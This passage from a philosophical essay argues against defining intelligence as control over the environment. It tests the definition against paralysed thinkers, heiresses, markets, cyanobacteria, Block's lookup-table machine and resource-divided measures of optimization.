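This conclusion is too weak to support the paraplegic-genius objection. The alien has no limbs that we know of, but it has a transmitter, and if it knew enough physics, it could change life on Earth considerably by teaching us some. An oracle that answered every question correctly would have enormous influence over anyone who believed it. Both are examples of intelligence that can exert control without movement. Of the cases on the list, only the brain in the vat could lack both movement and control, and only if it has no way to communicate.

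Will Conner, the reader who quoted the passage, objected that the comparison between Hawking and a brain in a vat was illegitimate, because Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own aims, with technological help for much of his adult life. Conner also thought the passage missed why people believe that intelligence requires a body. In his view, they think a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, not that there is anything special about flesh.

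Conner is right that Hawking is a poor example of a mind without a body. Hawking was also able-bodied while he grew up and learned his early physics, so his case can't show that a mind could *become* intelligent without ever acting on anything. But the paraplegic-genius objection is only that someone can keep her intelligence after losing most of her control. That remains true even if she has a body and aims, and needed to move around as a child to learn.

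Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that humans use their brains for motor control, so an alien without it would lack a human cognitive ability and might not be generally intelligent by the commentary's own standard. The word "almost" in that standard allows some exceptions. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the commentary, reports its authors' view that no individual can do every cognitive task and that other species have abilities humans lack. For example, an octopus can control its eight arms independently, and we don't consider humans less intelligent because they can't.

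### Pain without wincing, thought without action

Philosophers used similar cases to argue against logical behaviourism long before anyone applied them to AI. Logical behaviourism is the theory that statements about the mind can be translated into statements about what people do or would do. The control definition resembles this theory in explaining something apparently mental by its outward effects.

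The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, attacked logical behaviourism with a story about pain. He imagined a community of "super-spartans", who for ideological reasons have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are hurt. If asked, they say in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. Putnam then supposed that after millions of years their children are born already sharing these beliefs, so that not even a baby cries. Finally he imagined "super-super-spartans", who won't even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. They feel pain and know that they do, but they behave exactly as if they felt nothing. If that story is coherent, no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain.

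Putnam explained the mistake by comparing pain with a disease. Before doctors knew what caused polio, they identified it by its symptoms, yet a doctor could sensibly say that a patient with every textbook symptom might not have it. If "polio" had meant the symptoms, that statement would have been a contradiction. The word meant whatever normally caused the symptoms, and a cause can occur without its usual effects. A critic of the control definition can say the same about intelligence. It normally produces control, and we learn to recognize it that way, but it is not a contradiction to say "she can't move a finger and she's as sharp as ever."

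A behaviourist might reply that nobody could ever find out whether a super-super-spartan was in pain. Putnam answered by imagining that human brains emit waves that we can decode into a person's unspoken thoughts, and that the same code turns the waves from a super-super-spartan's brain into sentences like "This pain is intolerable". Although a spike of electrical activity could have almost any cause, few causes could produce a signal that decodes simply into coherent English.

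Speech implants now do a modest version of this, though they mostly decode attempts to speak, not private thoughts. Putnam's reasoning still applies, but some of the coherence may come from the language model in the decoder, so a fluent sentence is weaker evidence of the patient's thinking than it would be with the simple code he imagined.

The super-spartans could wince if they changed their minds, so they are not a counterexample to a definition based on *ability*. The British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that lack even the ability. The "weather watchers" in his book *Mental Reality* are rooted to the ground. They have sensations, thoughts and desires and take a passionate interest in the local weather, but they cannot act and aren't even disposed to. Strawson treats beliefs, desires and other mental phenomena as things "in the head", and he uses the weather watchers to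 argue that having a mind does not consist in being disposed to behave in certain ways.

The story is about having a mind at all, but it extends easily to intelligence. One weather watcher might learn to predict storms two days ahead, while another was surprised every time it rained. The first seems more intelligent, although neither can avoid getting wet. Yudkowsky and Soares could partly agree, because they count prediction as well as steering. Someone who defines intelligence by control alone would have to rate both watchers at zero.

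The definition is meant to cover intelligence wherever it occurs, so it should apply to weather watchers even if it is doubtful that they could ever exist. Natural selection would be unlikely to produce a brain that used a lot of energy but made no difference to survival. However, locked-in patients show that a thinking brain can lose nearly all its means of action without having evolved to be that way.

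### Control through other people

The quickest reply to the objection is that Hawking controlled a great deal, since he sold millions of books, supervised students and influenced what other physicists worked on. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), an article from a London neuroscience institute, observes that many people regard movement as our entire output, speech included. On that view, everyone acts on the world by contracting muscles, and Hawking, who in his last years worked his computer with a muscle in his cheek, had fewer he could contract. What matters is the effect of the movement, and a twitch that leads to a published paper may change more than a day of digging.

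This reply is correct that Hawking is a poor example of a man with almost no control, but it doesn't save the definition. Suppose his computer's battery goes flat and nobody notices for several hours. During that time he can't ask for a glass of water or publish anything. If he spends the time working out a problem about black holes, he is hardly less intelligent than he was before the battery went flat.

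A defender could say that an afternoon is too short, and that we should measure control over a lifetime. But two equally gifted women with locked-in syndrome could differ enormously in how much they control for the rest of their lives, because other people treat them differently. One might have a devoted assistant who spends hours taking dictation, while the other is in an understaffed ward where nobody has realized that she is conscious.

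The reply also makes control depend on reputation. Newspapers printed what Hawking dictated, but nobody would read the same words from an unknown patient. If influence through other people counts as intelligence, Hawking became more intelligent when he became famous.

### Paralysis as packing material

A better reply is that intelligence is a general ability to manipulate the environment. A paralysed person keeps this general ability, just as a pianist without a piano keeps the ability to play, and has lost only specific abilities, such as being able to open this door now. If so, the second premise of the argument is false.

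On this account, paralysis could mask intelligence, in the sense philosophers give that word. A fragile glass packed in soft material won't break when someone drops the box, but it is still fragile, because the packing only masks its tendency to break. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle (2022) mention this example in *Extended Intelligence* while discussing what it means to call intelligence a disposition, that is, a tendency to do certain things in certain circumstances.

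The comparison works only if the body counts as part of a person's surroundings. If the body is part of the person, a broken neck is more like toughening a glass, which removes its fragility, than like packing it, which only masks the fragility. The original objection then applies again.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) develops a version of the reply in more detail, to give behaviourism its best chance before refuting it on other grounds. Block considers a definition based on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Under this definition, intelligence is the disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Paralysed people are a counterexample, since they are not disposed to say anything. Block notes that they show only that the disposition is not necessary for intelligence, and leave open whether it is sufficient.

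Block then replaces "disposition" with "capacity". To a first approximation, a disposition is a long list of statements like "if the system receives input i, it produces output o". A capacity adds a condition on the system's internal state: "if the system is in internal state s and receives input i, it produces output o". For a human, the internal states include suitable beliefs and desires, and working organs for taking in information and responding. Someone dosed with curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, isn't disposed to answer a question but still has the capacity to. Block concludes that paralysed people and brains in vats are not counterexamples to the revised definition, because they have the capacity to respond sensibly and lack only the means to exercise it.

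This is a real answer to the objection, but a defender of the control definition would have to change it in two ways. Block uses "intelligent" to mean something like having thought or reason at all, and says he does not mean the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. The control definition is about that comparative sense. Its defender therefore has to say how much a paralysed woman would achieve if her body worked, not just that she would do something sensible. That requires deciding what body, tools and helpers she would have.

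The other change is to what the definition is about. Block himself raises the worry that mentioning internal states concedes too much for a genuine behaviourist. If we set aside paralysis because it only blocks the ability, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also set aside prison, poverty and an unhelpful family. Once we set aside every obstacle outside the brain, we are left with how well the brain chooses, which is close to what the critic meant by intelligence. We also lose a supposed advantage of the definition, that anyone can observe intelligence by looking at what a person has changed.

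Barack and Jaegle would object to locating intelligence entirely in the brain. They hold that only an agent together with its context can be intelligent. One of their examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease who finds his way around Manhattan much better with a notebook than without, and they conclude that the man and notebook together are more intelligent than the man alone. By the same reasoning, Hawking with a working speech computer would be more intelligent than Hawking with one whose battery was flat.

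They need some limit on what counts as context, however, or the oxygen in the air would be part of the man's intelligence too. They suggest leaving out whatever people need for nearly every kind of task. Nobody can navigate, play tennis or do mathematics without oxygen, so it is only a background condition. But working muscles are almost as widely useful as oxygen, at least for tasks that end in a visible result. If muscles are also a background condition, paralysis takes away something a person needs to show her intelligence, but no part of the intelligence itself.

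### Which body to imagine

If someone became paralysed last night, the obvious body to imagine her in is the one she had yesterday. But two equally clever patients would then get different scores if one had been a champion rower and the other frail, because the rower's old body could do things the frail woman's never could. Imagining everyone in the same standard body would remove that difference, but the definition would then measure a person's control in a body that nobody has.

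Someone paralysed from birth has no such starting point. She has never walked, reached for a toy or learned how hard to grip an egg. If a surgeon repaired her nerves, she would at first control her limbs about as well as a newborn does. To suppose that she would do well with a healthy body, we would also have to imagine that she had spent years practising with it, which means imagining a different life, with different experiences and perhaps a differently organized brain.

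In a footnote, Block distinguishes the capacities someone has from those he might have had. Jimmy Carter could conceivably have had a womb surgically implanted, but that doesn't mean that the actual Jimmy Carter had the capacity to bear children. Similarly, a woman paralysed since birth might have had the ability to build a house. A builder paralysed by a fall from a roof last week still has that ability, and the paralysis masks it, but it is much less clear that this is true of the woman.

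People who have never had much use of their bodies can plainly be intelligent. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had severe cerebral palsy from birth, typed with a pointer strapped to his forehead and won a major British literary prize. We can see that he was clever without knowing what he would have done with working hands. A defender of the definition can reply that using the pointer to write a prize-winning book is itself a kind of control. But the pointer only revealed his talent with words, much of which he must have had before he typed his first sentence.

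Another option is to compare the signals a brain sends down the spinal cord with all the signals it could have sent, as a reader suggests in the comments on *mathematical measures of optimization power*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Paralysed people would not count as less intelligent "just because 'raise arm' isn't an option for them", since no signal from their brains would raise the arm. The reader adds that having less freedom doesn't make a man in a prison cell less intelligent.

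Another commenter pointed out that if the damage is in the brain and not in the nerves or muscles, the patient's score still falls, so two people who are equally unable to move can get different scores depending on where the injury is. In locked-in syndrome, for example, a stroke in the brainstem blocks commands before they reach the spinal cord, although the parts of the brain that reason and plan may be unharmed. To treat these patients fairly, the boundary would have to run through the brain, between the parts that decide and the parts that pass the decision on. Drawing it there requires some idea of which parts do the thinking, and the control definition was meant to work without one.

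The same question arises with uninjured animals such as dolphins. They have flippers instead of hands and live in water, where they can't light a fire, so even a brilliant dolphin could not have built a steam engine. A crab's claws make it better equipped to pick up and move things, but few people would conclude that crabs are more intelligent than dolphins.

The general-ability reply doesn't help here, because a dolphin has no blocked ability to use hands. It never had hands, and a dolphin with hands and the brain to control them would be a different animal. A better defense is that the definition usually refers to an agent's own aims. Dolphins want fish and are good at getting them. They herd shoals together, and some carry sponges on their snouts for protection while they search the seabed. Measured against what it wants, a dolphin may control quite a lot. But so may a crab, whose wants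 are presumably simpler, and then the definition gives no obvious reason to rank the dolphin as more intelligent.

### Accepting that she is less intelligent

The remaining reply is to deny the third premise. If someone stipulates that "intelligence" means control of the environment, then the woman who became paralysed overnight did lose most of her intelligence in that sense.

This is logically unanswerable, but the speaker now needs another word for what the woman has kept, because people will still need to talk about it. Her doctors will want to know whether the accident affected her mind as well as her body, so that they can decide whether to explain the treatment to her or only to her relatives. If they used the stipulated meaning, they would have to record that her intelligence collapsed after the accident, partly recovered when the speech computer arrived, and fell again every time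 the battery ran out.

A defender who offers the definition as an improvement on the everyday concept has to show that it groups cases more usefully. Zoologists did this when they stopped counting whales as fish, because whales resemble other mammals in their anatomy and in how they breathe and feed their young. The control definition groups a paralysed physicist with people who have little control because they reason badly, though they have little else in common. Someone who wanted to predict which of them could follow a proof, learn Portuguese or make good use of a new speech implant would have to separate them again.

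## Control without intelligence: money, strength, markets and microbes

A defender of the control definition could concede, because of the paraplegic genius, that intelligence doesn't require control, and still hold that control is sufficient for it, so that anything able to change its surroundings to suit itself is intelligent. Alan Turing made a similar concession about his test. As Block points out, Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still fail to pass for a human, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine did pass.

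### A billion dollars overnight

A woman who inherits a billion dollars overnight can suddenly buy a newspaper or pay for a medical trial, but she is no better at algebra than she was the day before. The essay *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* makes this argument and allows that she might use some of the money to become more intelligent, for instance by giving up work to study. But she can achieve many goals without doing so. Physical strength, good looks, charisma and friends in high office raise the same problem, since they help people get what they want and we don't usually call them intelligence.

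The heiress's inheritance gave her more control without making her more intelligent, which is enough to refute a definition that treats the two as one quantity. She could already think before she inherited, so she is not an example of control with no intelligence.

A defender might reply that intelligence helps everywhere, while money helps only where there is something to buy. The essay accepts that a billion dollars would have been useless before about 1700 and will probably be useless after 3000. But it would have helped anyone, in any job and any country, between 1900 and 2020, which is already a wide range of environments. Factual knowledge usually counts as part of intelligence, yet knowing when each American president was born and died helps with far fewer goals than a billion dollars does.

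The best reply to the objection from paralysis works even better against the objection from money. Giving a pianist a piano doesn't make her a better pianist. Likewise, the heiress may always have had the general ability to use a billion dollars and lacked only the money. Formal definitions can reach the same result by treating money as part of the environment. Money is then no objection, provided that the defender no longer measures intelligence by what a person can actually bring about.

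Strength is harder to exclude because it seems to belong to the agent. If one of two equally clever sisters takes up weightlifting, she can drag a fallen tree off the road and the other can't. She has aims, her strength serves many of them, and her muscles are her own. A defender of the definition can exclude her muscles by counting her body as part of her environment, but must then explain why her brain, which is also part of her body, doesn't count as environment too.

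A defender of the definition can accept that charisma counts as intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do so in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page of their book's online supplement, where they remark that "charisma isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". They use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates human brains from mouse brains, which includes an orator's power to move a crowd and a soldier's skill in aiming a rifle. This is reasonable, since charming people takes a lot of unconscious prediction of how they will react. But it doesn't help with the weightlifter's muscles or a film star's cheekbones. It also sorts abilities by the organ they come from, which is an odd test for a definition that is supposed to depend only on effects.

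The essay's more promising suggestion is that intelligence helps an agent choose or develop plans that serve its values, as well as carry them out, while wealth and strength mostly help with carrying them out. If a well-meaning donor is paying for a remedy that makes patients worse, more money lets her harm more patients, whereas a better understanding of medicine might lead her to stop. The essay compares this with a driver on the wrong road, who needs to change course rather than just drive faster.

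This test excludes muscles without requiring us to decide where the agent ends. It also comes close to what critics of the control definition want, because someone like the paralysed physicist, who chooses excellent plans but can't carry out any of them, would pass it.

### Gold, cockroaches and oxygen

Nobody would think a magic wand that turned whatever it touched to gold was clever, even though it would have extraordinary control if its goal were gold. Almost no rearrangement of the matter in a wooden chair, for example, would produce any gold.

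The natural answer is that the wand doesn't want anything, any more than a coin that always comes up heads wants to.

The psychologist William James gave a practical test for aims in 1890. An agent with an aim reaches the same end by different means when circumstances change. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they press against the card and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or finds another way round. Stockfish adapts in this way whenever its opponent plays an unexpected move, while the wand does the same thing every time.

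A defender could also object that the wand is good at only one thing. But Stockfish is good only at chess, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to say that it does some of the work of intelligence. Being narrow makes the wand less general, but to deny that the wand has any intelligence, the defender has to rely on the requirement that an intelligent thing have aims.

A wand that could grant any wish would remove the complaint about range, but the wishes would still be its owner's. Like the heiress, she would have far more control than before and be no more intelligent. If the wand had to work out for itself how to grant a difficult wish, it would begin to look intelligent, but then it would no longer be an example of control without thought.

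Viruses and cockroaches pose a problem for definitions of intelligence based on achieving goals in a wide range of environments, such as Legg and Hutter's. If their goals are to feed and multiply, they achieve them in a great many places. This success is partly an effect of grouping different viruses together. Viruses as a whole infect every kind of living thing, but a particular virus can usually infect only a few. The German cockroach has spread around the world mainly by living in heated buildings, so people are largely responsible for how similar its environments are.

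Even so, a cockroach is capable, and it passes James's test in a small way, since it will look for another crack if you block the first. The usual answer is to require a wide range of goals as well as environments. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with a peregrine falcon, which can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale, which can dive miles below the surface. Neither animal can do what the other does. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although natural selection never favoured our ancestors for flying or deep diving.

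The answer works, but it changes the definition of intelligence from the ability to get what one wants to the ability to get whatever one might have wanted. Cockroaches don't want to fly to the moon, so by their own standards they haven't failed by not doing it. To count it against them, we have to consider goals that they don't have and perhaps couldn't have.

Microbes are a real example of enormous effects without thought. According to *Three enzymes governed the rise of O2 on Earth* (2024), the Earth had no molecular oxygen before cyanobacteria, which split water for photosynthesis and release oxygen as a by-product. The gas built up slowly. Dodd, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*, date its first lasting rise to between about 2,430 and 2,060 million years ago. Oxygen passed a millionth of today's level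 at the start of that period, and may later have peaked at 1% to 40% of today's level before falling again. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) puts the rise at probably about 1% of the atmosphere, or roughly a twentieth of today's share.

Oxygen from cyanobacteria probably helped strip the air of methane, a greenhouse gas, and ice spread close to the Equator in some of the glaciations at the time. Biologists also suspect that the oxygen killed off many organisms that couldn't tolerate it (*Early-Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity*, 2024). If changing the environment were enough for intelligence, cyanobacteria would arguably be among the most intelligent beings in the Earth's history.

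Cyanobacteria had no aim in changing the air, however, so a definition that requires aims excludes them, as it excludes the wand. If we did credit them with an aim, it would presumably be to grow, but the same study found that cyanobacteria from early-branching lineages grow faster in an oxygen-free atmosphere like that of the early Earth. The change also wasn't entirely their doing. Dodd and colleagues think that an increase in the sea's phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds photosynthesis, probably contributed to the rise in oxygen.

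Requiring aims also rules out some of the evidence people give for human intelligence. Humans have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone burned coal for that purpose. The resulting warming therefore doesn't count as a sign of human intelligence, just as the oxygen that microbes added to the air doesn't count as a sign of theirs.

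### Markets, companies and natural selection

When a drought raises the price of wheat, bakers use more rye, a brewer hundreds of miles away changes a recipe, and farmers in another country sow wheat instead of the barley they had planned. None of them needs to know about the drought. The result looks as if someone who knew about the shortage had planned to reduce it. Unlike the wand, a market can also reach the same result in many ways, so if one port closes, the grain will probably arrive through another.

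In a January 2026 review for Reason, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues that markets meet the definition of intelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they predict scarcity and abundance through prices, then steer resources to the uses people value most. Markets grew out of countless individual decisions and nobody fully understands or controls them, yet they have produced prosperity rather than catastrophe. Chilson objects mainly that the definition includes something powerful and mostly harmless, more than that it includes something stupid. This suggests that intelligence in this sense need not be dangerous.

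Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted about half of this. They write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the stock market does the work of prediction in the narrow domain of short-term share prices. Another page of the supplement, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, offers the market as a real example of something smarter than any human. They imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes *Super Mario Bros.* The sellers already know about the game. If they didn't, the first hedge fund to find out would buy shares until the price reflected the news. Anyone who profits by trading on information that the price doesn't yet reflect makes the price more accurate.

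They claim that for most shares, most of the time, an ordinary person can't tell whether the price is too high or too low. They accept that prices can be wrong, and some of their friends made money by foreseeing what the COVID lockdowns would do to share prices.

That concession covers prediction, but Chilson's argument also requires markets to steer. It is less clear that a market steers in their sense, because traders have conflicting aims. One could say that the market aims to send goods to whoever will pay most for them, but this comes close to just describing trade. In a famine, a market may send grain away from hungry people who have no money. Two observers could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the market had steered successfully.

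Some writers accept this result. *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services and concludes that markets are more intelligent than unorganized humans. By that measure, however, discovering oil would make a country more intelligent.

Companies and governments are better candidates for intelligence than markets, since they have leaders and stated goals. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations are intelligent because we can model them as having preferences and they have a lot of optimization power. It reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on the risks of AI, that organizations are less versatile than human beings. That seems doubtful for large ones, since a government can run hospitals, build bridges and fight a war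 at once. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the reference site Arbital, gives a better reason to deny that companies are superintelligent. A company's share price often jumps when it finally abandons a mistake that many outsiders had seen for years. But this only limits how intelligent companies are. It doesn't show that they lack intelligence, since people also persist in mistakes that their friends can see.

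A defender of the definition can accept that markets and companies have some intelligence without conceding much, because they are full of people who think. Natural selection is a harder case. It has produced eyes, wings and bacteria that resist one antibiotic after another, often by several different routes, and it doesn't depend on anyone thinking. Some people who define intelligence as optimization are willing to call evolution a very slow and stupid intelligence. Others can exclude it by requiring prediction as well as control, since natural selection only preserves variants that happen to leave more descendants, but they must then give up the claim that control is sufficient for intelligence.

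### The machine with every answer in a table

The wand and the microbes don't count as intelligent because they don't behave much like intelligent agents, but Block designed a machine that behaves exactly like one. He used it to challenge his own definition, written to include paralysed people, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say.

People can type only so many words in an hour-long teletype conversation, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give if he sat her down at a teletype and asked her silly questions.

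The machine stores the list. When the questioner types sentence A, it finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for an hour, whatever the questioner says. The machine therefore has the capacity the definition requires, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun and typed it in.

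Block compares this with a story, which a colleague told him was true, about a man who played two grandmasters at once. He waited for the first to move, made the same move against the second, and then copied the second's answer back to the first. He seemed to be playing brilliant chess, but the grandmasters were playing each other. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about through a cosmic accident instead of the programmers' work, because all it does is search and copy.

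Block extends the design from a talking machine to a robot that acts in the physical world. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. We wouldn't call them unintelligent for that reason. But there are only finitely many such pictures of a given size, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. If the other senses work in the same way, programmers could in principle list a sensible action for every possible history of sensations. The robot could then build a house, run a company or talk its way out of prison as well as a person, by looking up each movement.

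The obvious objection is that nobody could ever make such a thing. Block works through the numbers for the talking version. There are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that only 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500,

which is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe, usually put at around 10^80.

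Block suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as storing shared openings only once and limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. But he thinks the objection fails even if the machine is physically impossible. His opponents were saying what intelligence *is*, and such an account has to hold in every case that makes sense, including those the laws of physics rule out. He also doesn't need a rival theory to reject theirs. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without knowing what life is.

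This depends on what the definition is for. If a defender offers control as a useful replacement for the everyday concept, as zoologists did with "fish", the definition doesn't have to give the right verdict on a table larger than the universe. Block considers a version of this reply, on which the definition is justified by helping psychology. He answers that nobody had given any reason to expect it to help, and that his machine would violate the laws of physics, not those of psychology. The second answer is weaker, because a scientific concept only has to sort the things that scientists might come across, and nobody will come across this machine.

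Another response is to require efficiency, as Yudkowsky does when he defines intelligence relative to the resources spent. Similarly, Daniel Dennett suggested to Block in 1978 that sensible responses count as intelligence only if the system produces them without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this condition gives up the principle at stake, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also thought it was ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, a trimmed version of his table might qualify. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, humans might not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it.

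Block also describes a machine that avoids the explosion by calculating the path of every particle in your body and moving a robot as you would have moved. He believes it wouldn't be thinking, but admits his argument is incomplete. The intuition is much weaker here than it is for the table, because a machine that calculates everything your brain does at least goes through something with the structure of your reasoning.

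The other replies don't rule out the robot with the table either. It finds its way round walls as Romeo would, so it has aims by any test based on behaviour, and its range of goals is as wide as a person's. Treating its table as a separate resource, like the billion dollars, would leave no agent to assess. The weightlifter's muscles also remain a counterexample unless someone shows why her body is part of her surroundings and her brain is not.

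The remaining option is to accept the result. Someone who wants to know what a machine might do to the world has a good reason to accept it, because a robot that acted like a brilliant general would be as dangerous as one, however it chose its actions. But even that person has a practical reason to examine how it chooses them. If the robot follows a table that covers one hour, it has no entry for the sixty-first minute, whereas a general can cope with a war that lasts longer than anyone expected. Block points out that the programmers could have made the table longer, and that people don't last for ever either. But the programmers would have had to write the entries for every extra minute in advance, which a general doesn't need.

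## Definitions that separate the mind from its body and resources

The paralysed physicist and the heiress illustrate the same problem with the control definition. What someone can bring about depends on more than her mind, but the definition credits all of it to her intelligence. Patel's questioner asked whether defining intelligence as achieving one's goals across many domains would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In Patel's own version, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

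Several writers have tried to keep the link between intelligence and success while leaving out armies, bank balances and biceps.

### Repairs in words

McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", excludes Stalin's tanks from his intelligence. It doesn't specify whose computation counts, so it is unclear whether the computing his general staff did for him is excluded too. The word "part" is also awkward. If one person addresses a letter correctly and another carries it, nobody can work out how much of its arrival was due to the address. But the address can be right even if the letter is never sent. McCarthy presumably had this kind of correctness in mind, since the paralysed physicist can work out the right thing to do even if nobody carries it out.

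McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, admitted that the definition was unfinished, because researchers could not yet "characterize in general what kinds of computational procedures we want to call intelligent". The definition therefore doesn't exclude Block's machine, since looking up an answer in a table is a computation. McCarthy would probably have said the machine had little intelligence. He complained that chess programs replaced understanding with huge amounts of calculation, which he thought showed that their designers didn't know the mechanisms needed to play efficiently. By that reasoning, a procedure's intelligence depends on its mechanisms, which the definition doesn't mention.

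In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He credited this definition to Legg, but in 2021 a reader called Linch pointed out that Legg's own definition is about achieving goals and doesn't contain the word "cognitive". Linch thought the difference mattered, and gave the example of a child who completes a visual pattern test without any particular interest in it. She does well on a cognitive task, but it is doubtful that she is achieving a goal of her own.

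Ngo replied that he had only meant to make the definition accessible to people who don't know the mathematics behind it. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which turns the definition into a formula, the agent sends out instructions and everything that carries them out is part of the environment. Someone who read only the English sentence might conclude that a stronger agent is more intelligent, so Ngo added "cognitive" to rule that out.

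One proposal is that intelligence helps an agent choose its plans, while money and strength mostly help to carry them out. This needs a qualification, because bodies and money also help people choose. A woman who can walk to the window can see that it is raining, and one who can afford a good lawyer can find out which contract not to sign. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* partly allows for this by specifying that money doesn't *directly* help an agent choose. It would be better to judge a plan by the information the planner had when she made it. By that standard, a bedridden patient who can't see the rain and plans a picnic has planned no worse than anyone else would have in her position.

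With that change, the proposal gives sensible results for both the physicist and the heiress. But it provides no way to compare two planners who face different problems. For example, a general who loses to a brilliant opponent may have made better choices than one who beats an incompetent opponent.

### Dividing by resources

In *Optimization*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by taking an agent's optimization power, which is how small a target it hit, in bits, and dividing it by the resources the agent used. An AI researcher had proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, its processing power and the amount of data it could take in. Yudkowsky thought these figures belonged in the divisor, because a big computer is a resource the system uses. He also calls evolution stupid by human standards because of the resources it used. It made the butterfly,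 which no engineer can do, but it needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time.

A commenter on *Optimization* says that without some correction of this kind, the "best" way to solve most problems would be to try every possibility.

Dividing achievement by resources works fairly well for the heiress if we count what she spends and ignore what she owns. A problem she could solve for five dollars before the inheritance still costs her five dollars afterwards. Division also helps with Hawking, who achieved a great deal with one cheek muscle. It doesn't help with a patient who has no control at all, because zero divided by any amount of resources is still zero.

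Dividing the score by the resources used also distorts comparisons. Suppose someone solves problems by guessing at random and keeping her best guess. With one guess she averages about 1.4 bits. With 1,024 guesses she averages about 10.8 bits, because each doubling of the number of guesses adds only about one bit. Her score per guess falls from 1.4 to about 0.01, so the same blind method looks more than a hundred times more intelligent with one guess than with 1,024. Economists avoid this problem by drawing a production function, which gives the output at every level of input. One can then compare two agents with the same resources without dividing anything. But the two agents' curves may cross, and then neither is simply the more intelligent.

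Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. That seems to match how we use the word "intelligent", though we might call the rat's brain more efficient.

Deciding what counts as a resource is also hard. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a follow-up to Yudkowsky's posts, proposes that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal leaves less for another. Money qualifies, but strength hardly does, since a weightlifter who drags a tree off the road today will be just as strong tomorrow. The commenter concludes that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals, because an agent that has achieved all its final goals has no reason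 to save resources.

Tools and other people's discoveries are not used up either. A reader of *Optimization* guessed that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might build a motor vehicle, whereas on a desert island he could manage a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he wrote of "optimization processes" and not just optimizers, since building a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science. The answer is reasonable, but it leaves the intelligence of the man on the island unmeasured.

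Yudkowsky had another version, which *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes as dividing by "the amount of prior optimization that had to be done on the system". This version excludes Block's machine, because its programmers had to do an enormous amount of work before it could answer any questions. The AI researcher François Chollet's measure of intelligence also accounts for the prior knowledge and experience a system needed to acquire its skills. But natural selection did a lot of prior work on human brains, and counting all of it would give humans a low score.

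### A formula for any agent in any environment

Legg and Hutter compare agents by giving each of them every problem that a computer could set. The agent and its environment take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if she is right. Her guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change her guess.

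The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments m in E, of 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m).

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, m) is π's expected total reward in environment m, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(m) is the Kolmogorov complexity of m, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes m on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

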